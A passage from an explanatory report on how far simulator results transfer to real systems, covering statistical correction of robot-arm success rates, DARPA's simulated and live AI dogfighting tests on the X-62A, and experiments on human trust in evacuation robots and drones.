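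With the more accurate simulator, 50 real trials give an estimate about as precise as 170 real trials would alone. The unrelated simulator makes the estimate worse than using only the real trials. For a success rate near 50 or 60 per cent, this simple method stops helping once the simulator's and the robot's results differ in about a quarter of the pairs. More simulated runs cannot fix that. In the first example, a million of them would only reduce the standard error from 6.3 points to 6.1, because nearly all of the error comes from the 50 pairs.

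Badithela and colleagues found savings of about this size with a real arm and a physics simulator. For one policy, tested on a varied set of objects, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72, and using the simulator cut the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20 per cent.

They then dropped one of the second policy's four starting positions, which was difficult in both simulation and reality. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. The simulations had reproduced the difficulty of the hard position but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. The correlation fell even though the simulator and the policy stayed the same, so a team can't rely on a correlation measured under one set of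 conditions to hold under another.

### The sampling assumption

The correction is valid only if the paired trials are randomly sampled from the same conditions as the large simulated set, and if those conditions represent the ones in which people will use the robot. In SureSim, testers draw a large set of situations, simulate them all, and repeat a random subset on the robot.

The estimate can be badly biased if the team chooses its real trials for convenience. Suppose the 12-point error in the example is an average over rigid objects, which make up three-quarters of the trials, and cloth, which makes up the rest. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 4 points for rigid objects and by 36 points for cloth. If the team runs real trials only on rigid objects because they are easier to reset, it will subtract only 4 points and report 66 per cent instead of 58, and the standard error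 will not reflect this bias.

Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet the assumption. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen goods, while many of the extra simulated objects came from online libraries of 3D models. Removing library objects unlike anything in the real set helped, but the two groups were still not random samples from one collection. The researchers say that a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models does not yet exist.

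Prediction-powered inference also corrects only the average success rate. A team that knows its robot succeeds 58 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether moving the basket will make it fail, and Zhang and colleagues found world models weakest at predicting the effect of such changes. To find out, the team would need paired trials with the basket in different places.

Rare failures are harder to measure. If a robot drops a knife once in 1,000 trials, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it won't drop one in 50 paired trials. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trials needed to estimate how often such failures happen, but it does not correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator and the robot agree in all 50 pairs, the simple formula gives a standard error of almost zero for the correction, although they could still disagree in nearly 6 per cent of all trials.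 SureSim uses confidence intervals designed for small samples, which stay wide enough to allow for disagreements not yet seen.

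## The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to flight

A fighter jet flown by a learned program could hit the ground or another aircraft, so testers get far fewer attempts than they do with a robot arm and take precautions on each one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, moved such programs from a simulator to a real jet in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. ACE aimed to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy and used the dogfight as its test problem. In a dogfight, two aircraft fight at close range, each trying to point its gun at the other.

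Dogfights are no longer typical of air combat, because better weapons and sensors have gradually made fighting beyond visual range the main type (*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, 2024). ACE chose the dogfight because human pilots have to master its manoeuvres before they move on to more complicated missions.

### Five wins in a simulator

Before any flights, DARPA held a competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, and eight teams supplied programs, called agents, to fly a simulated F-16 (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). APL also wrote practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level, while the most advanced had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

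In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems, a small contractor, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. Most of its wins came from quick, accurate shots as the two aircraft flew towards each other. In the fifth fight, Banger avoided the early shots with aggressive manoeuvres but still lost.

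Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Dogfighting may suit learned agents very well, but there is also good evidence that the simulation favoured them.

### What the simulated agents knew

Fifty times a second, the simulator gave each agent the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. The agent replied with commands for the throttle and control surfaces. It damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide extending from the agent's nose. The damage per second was

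*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500,

where *d* is the distance in feet. A second of accurate aim at 500 feet therefore did two and a half times as much damage as a second at 2,000 feet.

With such a narrow cone, small errors in the data would matter a great deal. Suppose the opponent crosses in front of the agent at 400 knots, 2,000 feet away, and the agent's information is a tenth of a second old. In that time the opponent has moved about 68 feet, or nearly 2 degrees as seen by the agent. The cone reaches only 1 degree to either side, so an agent aiming at the old position would miss. It could estimate the new position from the opponent's speed and direction, but a real radar measures those imperfectly too.

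Exact data are especially useful in a head-on attack. Two aircraft approaching each other at 400 knots each take less than two seconds to close from 3,000 feet to 500. In that time an agent can correct its aim about 90 times. APL designed Banger's headset display to match the information the agent received, but he still had to read the display and move the stick. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered an agent, notes that fighter pilots rarely attempt head-on shots and do not usually train in virtual reality.

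The simulated agents could also take risks that a real pilot would avoid. A fight ended when one aircraft ran out of "health" or dropped below 1,000 feet, or after 300 seconds. Pope and colleagues describe no penalty for a near collision in the simulator's scoring. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent in the simulator had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

DeMay and colleagues accept that perfect information was unrealistic, but they present the result as one way to build people's confidence in automated aircraft. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at the time, was more cautious, telling Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats" and that pilots never trust anything based on simulation alone.

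Changing the computer could alter the result of a simulated fight. Lockheed Martin's team found that the same network, given the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Over thousands of commands, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. As in the CubeSat's processor tests, the fault lay outside the simulated physics. The team suspected rounding, and trained its networks on rounded numbers so that they would behave alike on both processors.

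### A jet that can imitate other jets

DARPA originally planned to go from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft, including a propeller plane and a miniature jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Instead, it went straight to a full-size fighter, the X-62A VISTA. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, Javorsek's successor, said in a DARPA release republished by Space War that this saved a year or more.

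The Defense Department's 2025 guidebook recommends the small-aircraft stage that ACE skipped. A small drone could have exposed a dangerous fault without risking a crew. But a miniature jet handles differently from an F-16, so ACE would have had to adapt its agents to the small jet and then back to the F-16.

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its computer calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond to a command, then moves the X-62A's control surfaces to produce the same motion. According to Aerospace Testing International, the upgrades that made it suitable for ACE included new model-following software and a system that lets an autonomous program fly the simulated aircraft. The air and the forces on the airframe are real, a considerable advantage over a ground simulator, but the X-62A cannot imitate a turn tighter than it can fly.

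Agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, making several flights over several days from Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL supplied the agents.

The opponents and weapons in these first flights were simulated. This was a form of LVC testing, in which a real jet flew against an aircraft that existed only in its computer. A bad decision could not cause a collision with the opponent, and testers could start each fight from any positions they chose. The flights tested whether the agent could control a real aircraft through violent manoeuvres, but not whether it could cope with a human opponent, because the simulated one could do only what its programmers had written or what it had learned in simulation.

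### Limits and last-minute changes

A safety pilot on board could take control from the agents. The aircraft also has a system of "safety trips", which monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe operating range, according to The Air Current. This system is an example of runtime assurance and has a much longer record than the agents it supervises. Engineers proved it in the late 1990s, and it stayed the same when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft for machine learning.

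Testers also agreed on conditions for stopping a fight. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one was a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the limit in the 2020 simulator.

| | Simulated fights in 2020 | X-62A flights |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a real opponent | None needed, because the simulator supplied exact values | Must come from sensors or a data link |
| Minimum altitude | 1,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
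| Rules to keep pilots safe | Not yet part of the agent's training | Required |
| Result of a serious mistake | A lost fight | The safety pilot or the safety trips intervene |

Edwards Air Force Base says that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They made changes between flights and, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air.

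With such speed, a team that finds a fault in the morning may be able to test a correction the same day. But it also makes the test record harder to interpret, because any of these changes, like the update behind Waymo's school-bus fault, could have broken something that worked before. Regression tests in simulation would catch only faults that the simulator could reproduce.

### Against a crewed F-16

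In September 2023, after the flights against simulated opponents, the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot (DefenseScoop, 2024). The X-62A flew both defensive and offensive manoeuvres. The safety pilots never needed to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

DARPA and the Air Force declined to say who won. Hefron told Defense News that the purpose was to show that the agents could be tested safely in a dangerous setting. There may be good military reasons to keep the score secret, and a score would mean little without the starting positions and rules of each fight. But DARPA had broadcast the 5–0 result from the simulator, where the agent had perfect information, and the public cannot tell whether its successors did as well in the air.

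The programme has also published little about how flight differed from simulation. After the first flights, Hefron acknowledged that there were differences. The clearest example comes from Shield AI (2025), which says that simulation and real flight did not match one-to-one, and that pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limits the closing speed according to the distance. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

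For example, an aircraft 3,000 feet behind its target and closing at 300 feet per second would reach it in ten seconds. If it kept that closing speed, it would have just over three seconds left at 1,000 feet. A rule that limits the closing speed to a tenth of the remaining distance each second would slow it to 100 feet per second by then, again leaving ten seconds.

This example suggests that the fault lay at least partly in the agent's objective. An agent trained to win quickly would close too fast even in a simulator with perfect aerodynamics. Comparing the simulated and real flight paths might not have revealed the problem, since they could have matched closely. It took pilots to recognise that the approach was bad. Lockheed Martin's 2020 agent had a similar safeguard in simulation, where the reward for closing in from behind shrank as the aircraft got nearer, to discourage overshooting.

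### What the flights support

The flights are good evidence that a learned agent can control a real fighter in hard manoeuvres near another aircraft, and that testers can run such fights safely within strict limits. The Air Force called this a transformational moment. The Air Current was more reserved. Because the conditions were so tightly constrained, it said that the Air Force and DARPA had "sort of" given AI control of a fighter.

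Even if a single, unchanging system had flown all 21 flights without a takeover, its true takeover rate could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. The agents changed throughout, so this calculation does not strictly apply to any of them. The safety trips and the presence of a trained pilot stayed the same. The record is therefore better evidence for the safety of flying with those safeguards than for the safety of any particular agent, and it gives little support for flying an agent without them.

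The flights also don't show how an agent would perform against an opponent unlike those in its training. In the 2020 trials, Lockheed Martin trained its agent against itself and thirty other opponents, but how well its individual networks performed still depended on whom they fought and where the aircraft started. One network won an average of 28 fights out of 100 against the most aggressive test opponents and 22 against the most defensive. The team combined several networks partly to deal with this. A pilot using an unfamiliar tactic could still reveal a weakness that none of the training opponents had exposed.

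The source of an agent's information also matters. If a friendly F-16 transmits its own position, the agent learns far more than it would from an enemy. In December 2025, the defence company RTX announced a contract to fit the X-62A with a radar, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). With the radar, testers could measure how agents cope when the aircraft itself has to find and follow its target.

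### Measuring how far pilots trust the agent

After the 2020 trials, DARPA (2020) said that ACE would move on to real aircraft and measure pilots' trust there. DARPA wanted pilots to leave the flying to an agent while they managed the wider battle, so they would have to look away from the fight. Checking the agent constantly would leave them little time for anything else, but if they never checked it, they might miss a fatal mistake.

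The University of Iowa ran flights for ACE in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, using cockpit sensors to record the pilot's physical responses. *Automating Flight Control*, a trade article, explains that a safety pilot carried out the agent's commands. This let researchers study pilots under real acceleration before any agent was ready to fly a fighter. But the pilot being studied might relax because they trusted the safety pilot to ignore a dangerous command, and the sensors could not distinguish that from trust in the agent.

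Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report results from nine pilots and nine live-flight situations. Each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring an agent in charge of the aircraft during a dogfight. The researchers recorded each pilot's gaze, mental workload and task performance, and when the pilot switched off the agent. They checked these indicators against traditional questionnaires and concluded that signs of trust can be measured objectively and in real time.

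This is a useful step, but nine pilots is a small sample, and the indicators don't show whether the trust was justified. Two pilots might each glance at their agent once every ten seconds, though one agent wins nearly all of its fights and the other loses half. The eye tracker would record the same trust in both pilots, but the second pilot's trust may be badly misplaced. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to classify trust as appropriate, too high or too low.

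Workload is also a difficult indicator because, if it rises whenever the opponent gets close, a rise may reflect the state of the fight more than any doubt about the agent. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examined how workload varies with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the pilot's display.

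The software company SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's trust research, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. It also built a virtual-reality dogfight simulator to test ways of telling the pilot how the agent was doing. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes three cues in the pilot's headset. One showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another gave the estimated chance of winning, such as 75 per cent within the next 30 seconds. The third warned of upcoming hard turns.

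Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate. The turn warning did not fully work during the evaluation, and Taylor expected it to be more useful in an aircraft, where pilots feel the turns. He does not report the number of participants or any measured change in trust, so these are early impressions.

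A wrong win estimate could do harm. SoarTech planned to assess the agent by its past performance in similar situations, which for a new agent would come mostly from simulation. An agent that looked good only because its simulator was unrealistic would then get a high estimate in a real fight, and the precise number would give the pilot good reason to stop watching the agent. To check the display, researchers could collect the occasions in real flights when it showed 75 per cent and see whether the agent won about three-quarters of them.

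More recently, Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guides pilots' attention between the agent and their other tasks. ACE partly funded the work. Pilots experienced real combat manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to be in control. With the system on, pilots trusted the agent more, performed their tasks better and had a lower workload. The better performance and lower workload are good signs for the system, but the rise in trust is harder to judge, because it is an improvement only if pilots had trusted the agent too little before.

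*AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, describes a more public display of trust. On 2 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the team had been running tests for the flight since April. Kendall's willingness to fly shows that he trusted the aircraft and its crew, but a single well-prepared flight can't show how an ordinary pilot would divide their attention on a busy mission.

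### From one test aircraft to many

The X-62A is still in use. In tests called Have Remy, which The Aviationist reported in February 2026, a Lockheed Martin agent flew it through manoeuvres to evade missiles. Students from the Air Force Test Pilot School took part. The agent had first trained in simulation, and monitors compared how the aircraft behaved in flight with how it had behaved in the simulator. Lockheed Martin says its engineers could test updates within hours and send them to the aircraft, confident that it would perform as expected.

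Those comparisons could be valuable if the company published how large the differences were, but they would still mainly cover how the aircraft moved. Nobody fires a real missile at a crewed test jet, so testers have to use a model of the missile to judge whether an evasive turn would have worked. If the simulated missile turns too slowly, the agent will have learned to evade a missile that is easier to escape than a real one, even if the real jet follows its simulated path perfectly.

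The X-62A is a single aircraft that can fly only a limited number of tests, and the US Air Force has now converted a group of standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control, and the conversion did not alter the jet's core software. DARPA will use the F-16s in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which covers combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side.

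Long-range combat is harder to simulate than a dogfight. An agent has to decide how to respond to an aircraft it may see only as an uncertain radar signal, while its opponent tries to hide from it or deceive it. A simulator that gives the agent exact positions, as APL's did in 2020, would leave out much of the problem. DARPA says AIR aims to make its models more predictive and faster to develop. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was running AIR at the time of the announcement, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in real warfare.

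DARPA expects AIR's results to help the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes software moving from a digital test environment to the X-62A and then to uncrewed test flights. Crewed test aircraft are a sensible middle step, because a pilot can recover from a fault on the X-62A or a VENOM F-16. An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot, so testers need to find such faults earlier or add an automatic backup.

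Pilots can also practise directing uncrewed aircraft before those aircraft are available. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes a Lockheed Martin test in which a person in another aircraft gave orders to two AI-controlled L-29s. The jets were real, but their sensors and weapons were simulated. The person could therefore learn how the jets responded to orders, but the sensor pictures were only as realistic as the simulation.

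Ground simulators give researchers more control than live flights do. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots each supervised four simulated Collaborative Combat Aircraft through six scenarios. In four scenarios, one aircraft made errors. Because the researchers chose which aircraft was unreliable, they could compare a pilot's trust in it with its performance. The live-flight measurements did not include this comparison. However, the simulator pilots faced only the errors that the researchers had thought to include.

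## Whether simulators teach people how far to trust a robot

An experimenter who decides in advance which simulated aircraft will make mistakes can check whether a pilot trusts the right ones. But the trust operators learn in a simulator helps them only if it carries over to the real machines they will work with. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from a robot meant to lead people out of burning buildings. About half of the people it had already failed once in a virtual emergency refused its help in the next one, while almost everyone followed it in a real corridor full of artificial smoke.

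### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation, which Hobbs and colleagues call seminal, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as leaving the robot in charge. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but an overworked operator may rely on an automated assistant without trusting it.

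Lee and See describe well-placed trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's abilities. Resolution is how much trust changes when those abilities change. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

Suppose a robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent of the time in fog, and meets both equally often. Its average success rate is about 78 per cent. An operator who expects 78 per cent in both conditions is right on average, but the estimate is 17 points too low in clear air and 18 points too high in fog. This operator's trust has no resolution, because it doesn't change when the robot's success rate does. An operator whose trust is more specific might know that fog affects the robot's camera but not its grip, and would watch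 the robot more closely as the fog came in.

Whether to rely on the robot also depends on how well the operator could do the job without it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this idea to Lee and Moray, who in 1994 related the use of automation to both trust and self-confidence. For example, an operator might succeed 85 per cent of the time by hand in any weather, and take over whenever that seems better than leaving the job to the robot.

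| What the operator expects of the robot (clear air, fog) | When the operator takes over | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 78%, 78% | Always | 85% |
| 98%, 90% | Never | 78% |
| 95%, 60% | In fog | 90% |
| 88%, 50% | In fog | 90% |

The last operator underestimates the robot in both fog and clear air but still makes the right decisions, much as a simulator for robot arms can rank policies correctly while getting their success rates wrong. The first operator would estimate the robot's overall reliability almost perfectly on a questionnaire, yet would have 50% more failures than the last. Trainers therefore need to ask about fog and clear air separately, and to watch what operators do.

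### A robot guide in a virtual building

In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard put 15 volunteers through seven virtual scenarios each to test how readily they would follow a robot to an exit. They and Alan Wagner then recruited larger groups online for the two experiments in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). Participants used their keyboards to find the way out of a virtual maze that resembled an office.

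Participants played two rounds, and before each one they chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A bad one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit, or went to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. Each robot behaved the same way in both rounds, so people who abandoned a bad robot were right to do so.

In the first experiment, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the second, the researchers asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time. Each round ended after 60 seconds. The second-round figures below cover only people who had used the robot in the first round.

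| | Money bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 106 | 129 |
| Chose the robot in the first round | 85% | 70% |
| Used a good robot again | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Used a bad robot again | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Said they trusted a bad robot in the second round | 24 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

With money at stake, 42 of the 60 people used the bad robot again, although nearly half of those 42 did not say they trusted it. In the simulated emergency, reliance fell nearly as far as trust. The correlation between people saying they trusted the robot and using it in the second round was 0.42 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a small bonus is a poor substitute for danger, and that a simulated emergency creates a real sense of risk.

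The emergency robot also had waving arms and a sign, and the time limit was stricter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threat to survival. In their comments, 13 of the 31 people who used a bad robot again in the emergency mentioned curiosity. Hardly anyone would follow an unreliable guide through a burning building out of curiosity, so the danger can't have felt very real to them.

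### The robot in a real corridor

The researchers next made the virtual test more like an ordinary visit to an office. The robot met each person at the entrance and led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. An emergency then began, and the robot offered to guide them out. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that the roundabout route again made people much less likely to trust the robot and to follow it.

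The team then staged the same events in a real building, in the experiment that *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes. An experimenter secretly steered the robot as it led each participant to a meeting room, and in some trials made it go round in circles in a nearby room on the way. In others the robot stopped altogether and a researcher said that it had broken down, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

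While the participant sat in the meeting room reading an article and completing a survey, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The participant opened the door to find the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit. An emergency exit sign pointed the other way, towards the door the participant had come in through.

Of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stayed beside it. All 13 people who had seen no failure followed it. R&D World quotes Robinette as saying that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. That is one fewer who followed or stayed than in the first count, which doesn't affect the result.

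If people had been as wary as in the simulated emergency, where about half used a bad robot again, the chance that at least 27 out of 29 would stay with it would be around two in a million. A fall as large as the one in the virtual experiments is therefore very unlikely. But the sample is too small to show that the failures made no difference, since the true share of people who stay with the robot after a failure could be as low as 77 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

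The team had expected the virtual result to hold. In simplified form, its theory puts the risk of following the robot at

*R* = *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the probability that the robot leads the person the wrong way and *L* is what the person would lose as a result. Seeing the robot fail should raise *p*, so fewer people should have followed it.

### Why people followed it

Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but they may have considered it irrelevant. The robot now had a lit emergency sign, and a person might reasonably suppose that a robot that is bad at finding meeting rooms has a separate, better-tested program for fires. In Lee and See's terms, this would be trust in one function of the robot, though misplaced.

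Another explanation is that people did not believe they were in danger. Some told the researchers they thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled it but felt no immediate threat. If they did feel safe, they may have been relying on the university to protect them, whatever the robot did.

Real alarm could also have made people more obedient. Wagner and colleagues cite research finding that people become passive in emergencies and accept most instructions. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. But people also obey robots when there is no emergency, so stress may add to this kind of compliance but is not necessary for it. Wagner and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who thought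 it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

The robot's physical presence may matter too. In a study by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were willing to throw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same robot told them by video from another room. A robot on a computer screen may also have less influence than one in the room.

The virtual experiments also stopped to ask people whether they wanted the robot's help, while nobody asked the participants in the corridor. The robot there was already pointing somewhere, and many participants said that they had not noticed the exit sign. They may not have realised that there was a decision to make, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence about trust. Pilot tests for the virtual experiments support this explanation. Some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except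 near the exit, so virtual participants could be just as persistent when nothing prompted them to reconsider.

Researchers could test these explanations in the same corridor by running the experiment with and without smoke, and having the robot ask half of each group whether they want to follow it. If asking made people much more cautious and removing the smoke changed little, the virtual experiments would have gone wrong mainly because they made people think about whether to follow the robot.

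### Measuring trust without real danger

Ethics committees prevent researchers from putting people in danger, so the corridor experiment was itself a simulation, with a real robot and building but an imaginary fire. People may have followed the robot more readily than they would in a real fire because they assumed that nothing could hurt them, or less readily because they were less afraid. The experiment shows that the virtual results did not transfer to a more realistic setting, but it can't show how people would behave in a real fire.

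The questionnaire answers did not transfer well either. In the corridor, 81 per cent of participants said following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. But in the virtual maze with the money bonus, 18 more people used a bad robot than said they trusted it. A researcher who measured only trust or only reliance would have drawn a different conclusion in each setting.

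Morra, Lamberti and colleagues (2019), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that heart rate changes in much the same way in driving simulators as on real roads, but is higher on real roads, probably because real driving is more stressful. Heart rate in a simulator can therefore be a good guide to which of two situations is more stressful and still underestimate how stressful both are.

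Whether people follow a robot also depends on the people around them. Participants in the corridor had no crowd to follow, but *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) reports that people in earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's advice. A building manager who relied on the corridor experiment might expect nearly everyone to obey the robot, but might doubt it was worth buying after seeing the crowd simulations. Neither setting included both a real robot and a real crowd.

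Wagner's group has since tried to make its simulations more realistic. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual-reality system that the group began to build because physical evacuations are hard to stage. For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people in physical evacuations and used the video to build models that predict where an evacuee will move next. They also tried the models on data from a similar simulated evacuation. Such models could make simulated crowds walk more like real ones. But the people filmed were following a robot in a staged emergency, so the models may reproduce whatever was artificial about it.

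### A plan to validate trust tests for drones

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, including Robinette, have proposed directly comparing people's trust in real and simulated drones. In *Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation*, Rezaei Khavas, Meriaux and colleagues (2023) plan to show people 16 videos of two drones flying through a tunnel. Each drone stays on course, strays by less than 25 centimetres, strays further or hits the wall, and every flight has a real and a simulated version. Viewers will answer questions about how far they would trust the drone on a mapping mission.

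The paper presents a plan but no results. It reports that in earlier work, simulation and reality produced the same trust ratings for collisions and lost communications, but it does not give the figures. Cheap simulated tests would be useful because crashing a real drone into a wall to film it can destroy the drone.

The proposed statistical test is weak, however, because the team would treat the lack of a significant difference between ratings of real and simulated videos, at a threshold of *p* = 0.1, as a sign that they match. Suppose 20 people rate the real videos and another 20 rate the simulated ones on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the simulation raises trust by 8 points, the test will miss the difference about 65 per cent of the time. A smaller study would miss it more often, so the simulator would be more likely to pass.

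A better method is to decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then show that the true difference is almost certainly smaller. With a limit of 5 points and the same spread of ratings, the team would need nearly 90 people in each group, even if the two averages came out identical.

Even a convincing match would show only that people rate a filmed drone and an animated one alike. Someone working beside a drone hears it, feels the air from its propellers and may get hurt. Comparing two sets of videos cannot show whether physical presence changes how people respond to robots.

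### What practice and information change

Some training programmes have aimed to raise trust rather than calibrate it. Mehrotra and colleagues recount that in the 1980s, after accidents in which operators ignored information from automated systems, developers created training and simulation programmes to increase operators' trust. This makes sense when people underuse a reliable system, but it would encourage them to rely too much on an unreliable one.

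Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) argue in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that operators should train with an autonomous system in many different scenarios, to expose both the system's behaviour and the operator's trust in it to varied conditions. They also want the system to communicate its goals, its limits and its understanding of the situation. A meta-analysis they cite gives a good reason to prepare operators for failures in particular. It found that performance dropped most after a failure when the automation had been carrying out actions itself, instead of only giving information or advice. The article argues for this kind of training but does not test it on operators.

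The virtual evacuations provide a little evidence about practice, because the first round worked as a very short lesson. A single failure lowered both trust and reliance. In the simulated emergency, about half of the people who had used a bad robot rightly refused to use it again, and nearly everyone who had used a good one rightly kept using it. However, each robot was either always good or always bad, so the experiments didn't test the harder skill of learning that a robot is good in clear air and bad in fog.

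They also don't show how long such a lesson lasts, because the second round came straight after the first. The two groups behaved differently in the two settings, but the people in the corridor had not practised with the virtual robot beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show how a person who trained in one setting would behave when working in the other.

To measure how well simulator training transfers to a real robot, researchers could train one group of operators in a simulator where fog makes the robot fail and another in a simulator without fog. Both groups would supervise the real robot some weeks later. If the first group took over in 80 per cent of foggy runs and 10 per cent of clear ones, it would have learned when to rely on the robot. If the second group took over in 30 per cent of both foggy and clear runs, it would have learned only general caution.

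Information can also change what people believe more than what they do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made users' confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Researchers who relied on a questionnaire alone would have concluded that the information worked.

Morra and colleagues tested displays for passengers in self-driving cars. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat on a moving platform while a simulated car drove them through a city. A display that gave a full picture of what the car had detected around it led to less stress than a simpler one, although it took more mental effort to follow. People who had used the fuller display were also more willing to try a real self-driving car.

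This may make passengers more comfortable, but the display did not make the car safer. If the real car were worse at detecting cyclists than the simulated one, the same display would make people more willing to ride in a car that deserved less trust.

People may also prefer a display that is not the safest, so asking drivers which one they like can lead a company to choose the wrong one. Morra and colleagues cite a study by Koo and colleagues of a car that braked automatically. Drivers drove most safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but this was hard work, and they preferred to hear only why.

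Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself. This could save lives if the robot knows that an exit is blocked, but if its map is out of date, a persuasive explanation could lead people away from a crowd that is going the right way.

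### Trust readiness levels

Hobbs and colleagues, who include staff from NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, have proposed a scale for how far people's trust in an autonomous spacecraft has progressed. It accompanies a separate scale for the technology's maturity.

| Level | Who has to be satisfied | What they have to find acceptable or understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The expected performance is acceptable |
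| 2 | Designer | The system's performance of its task is understandable |
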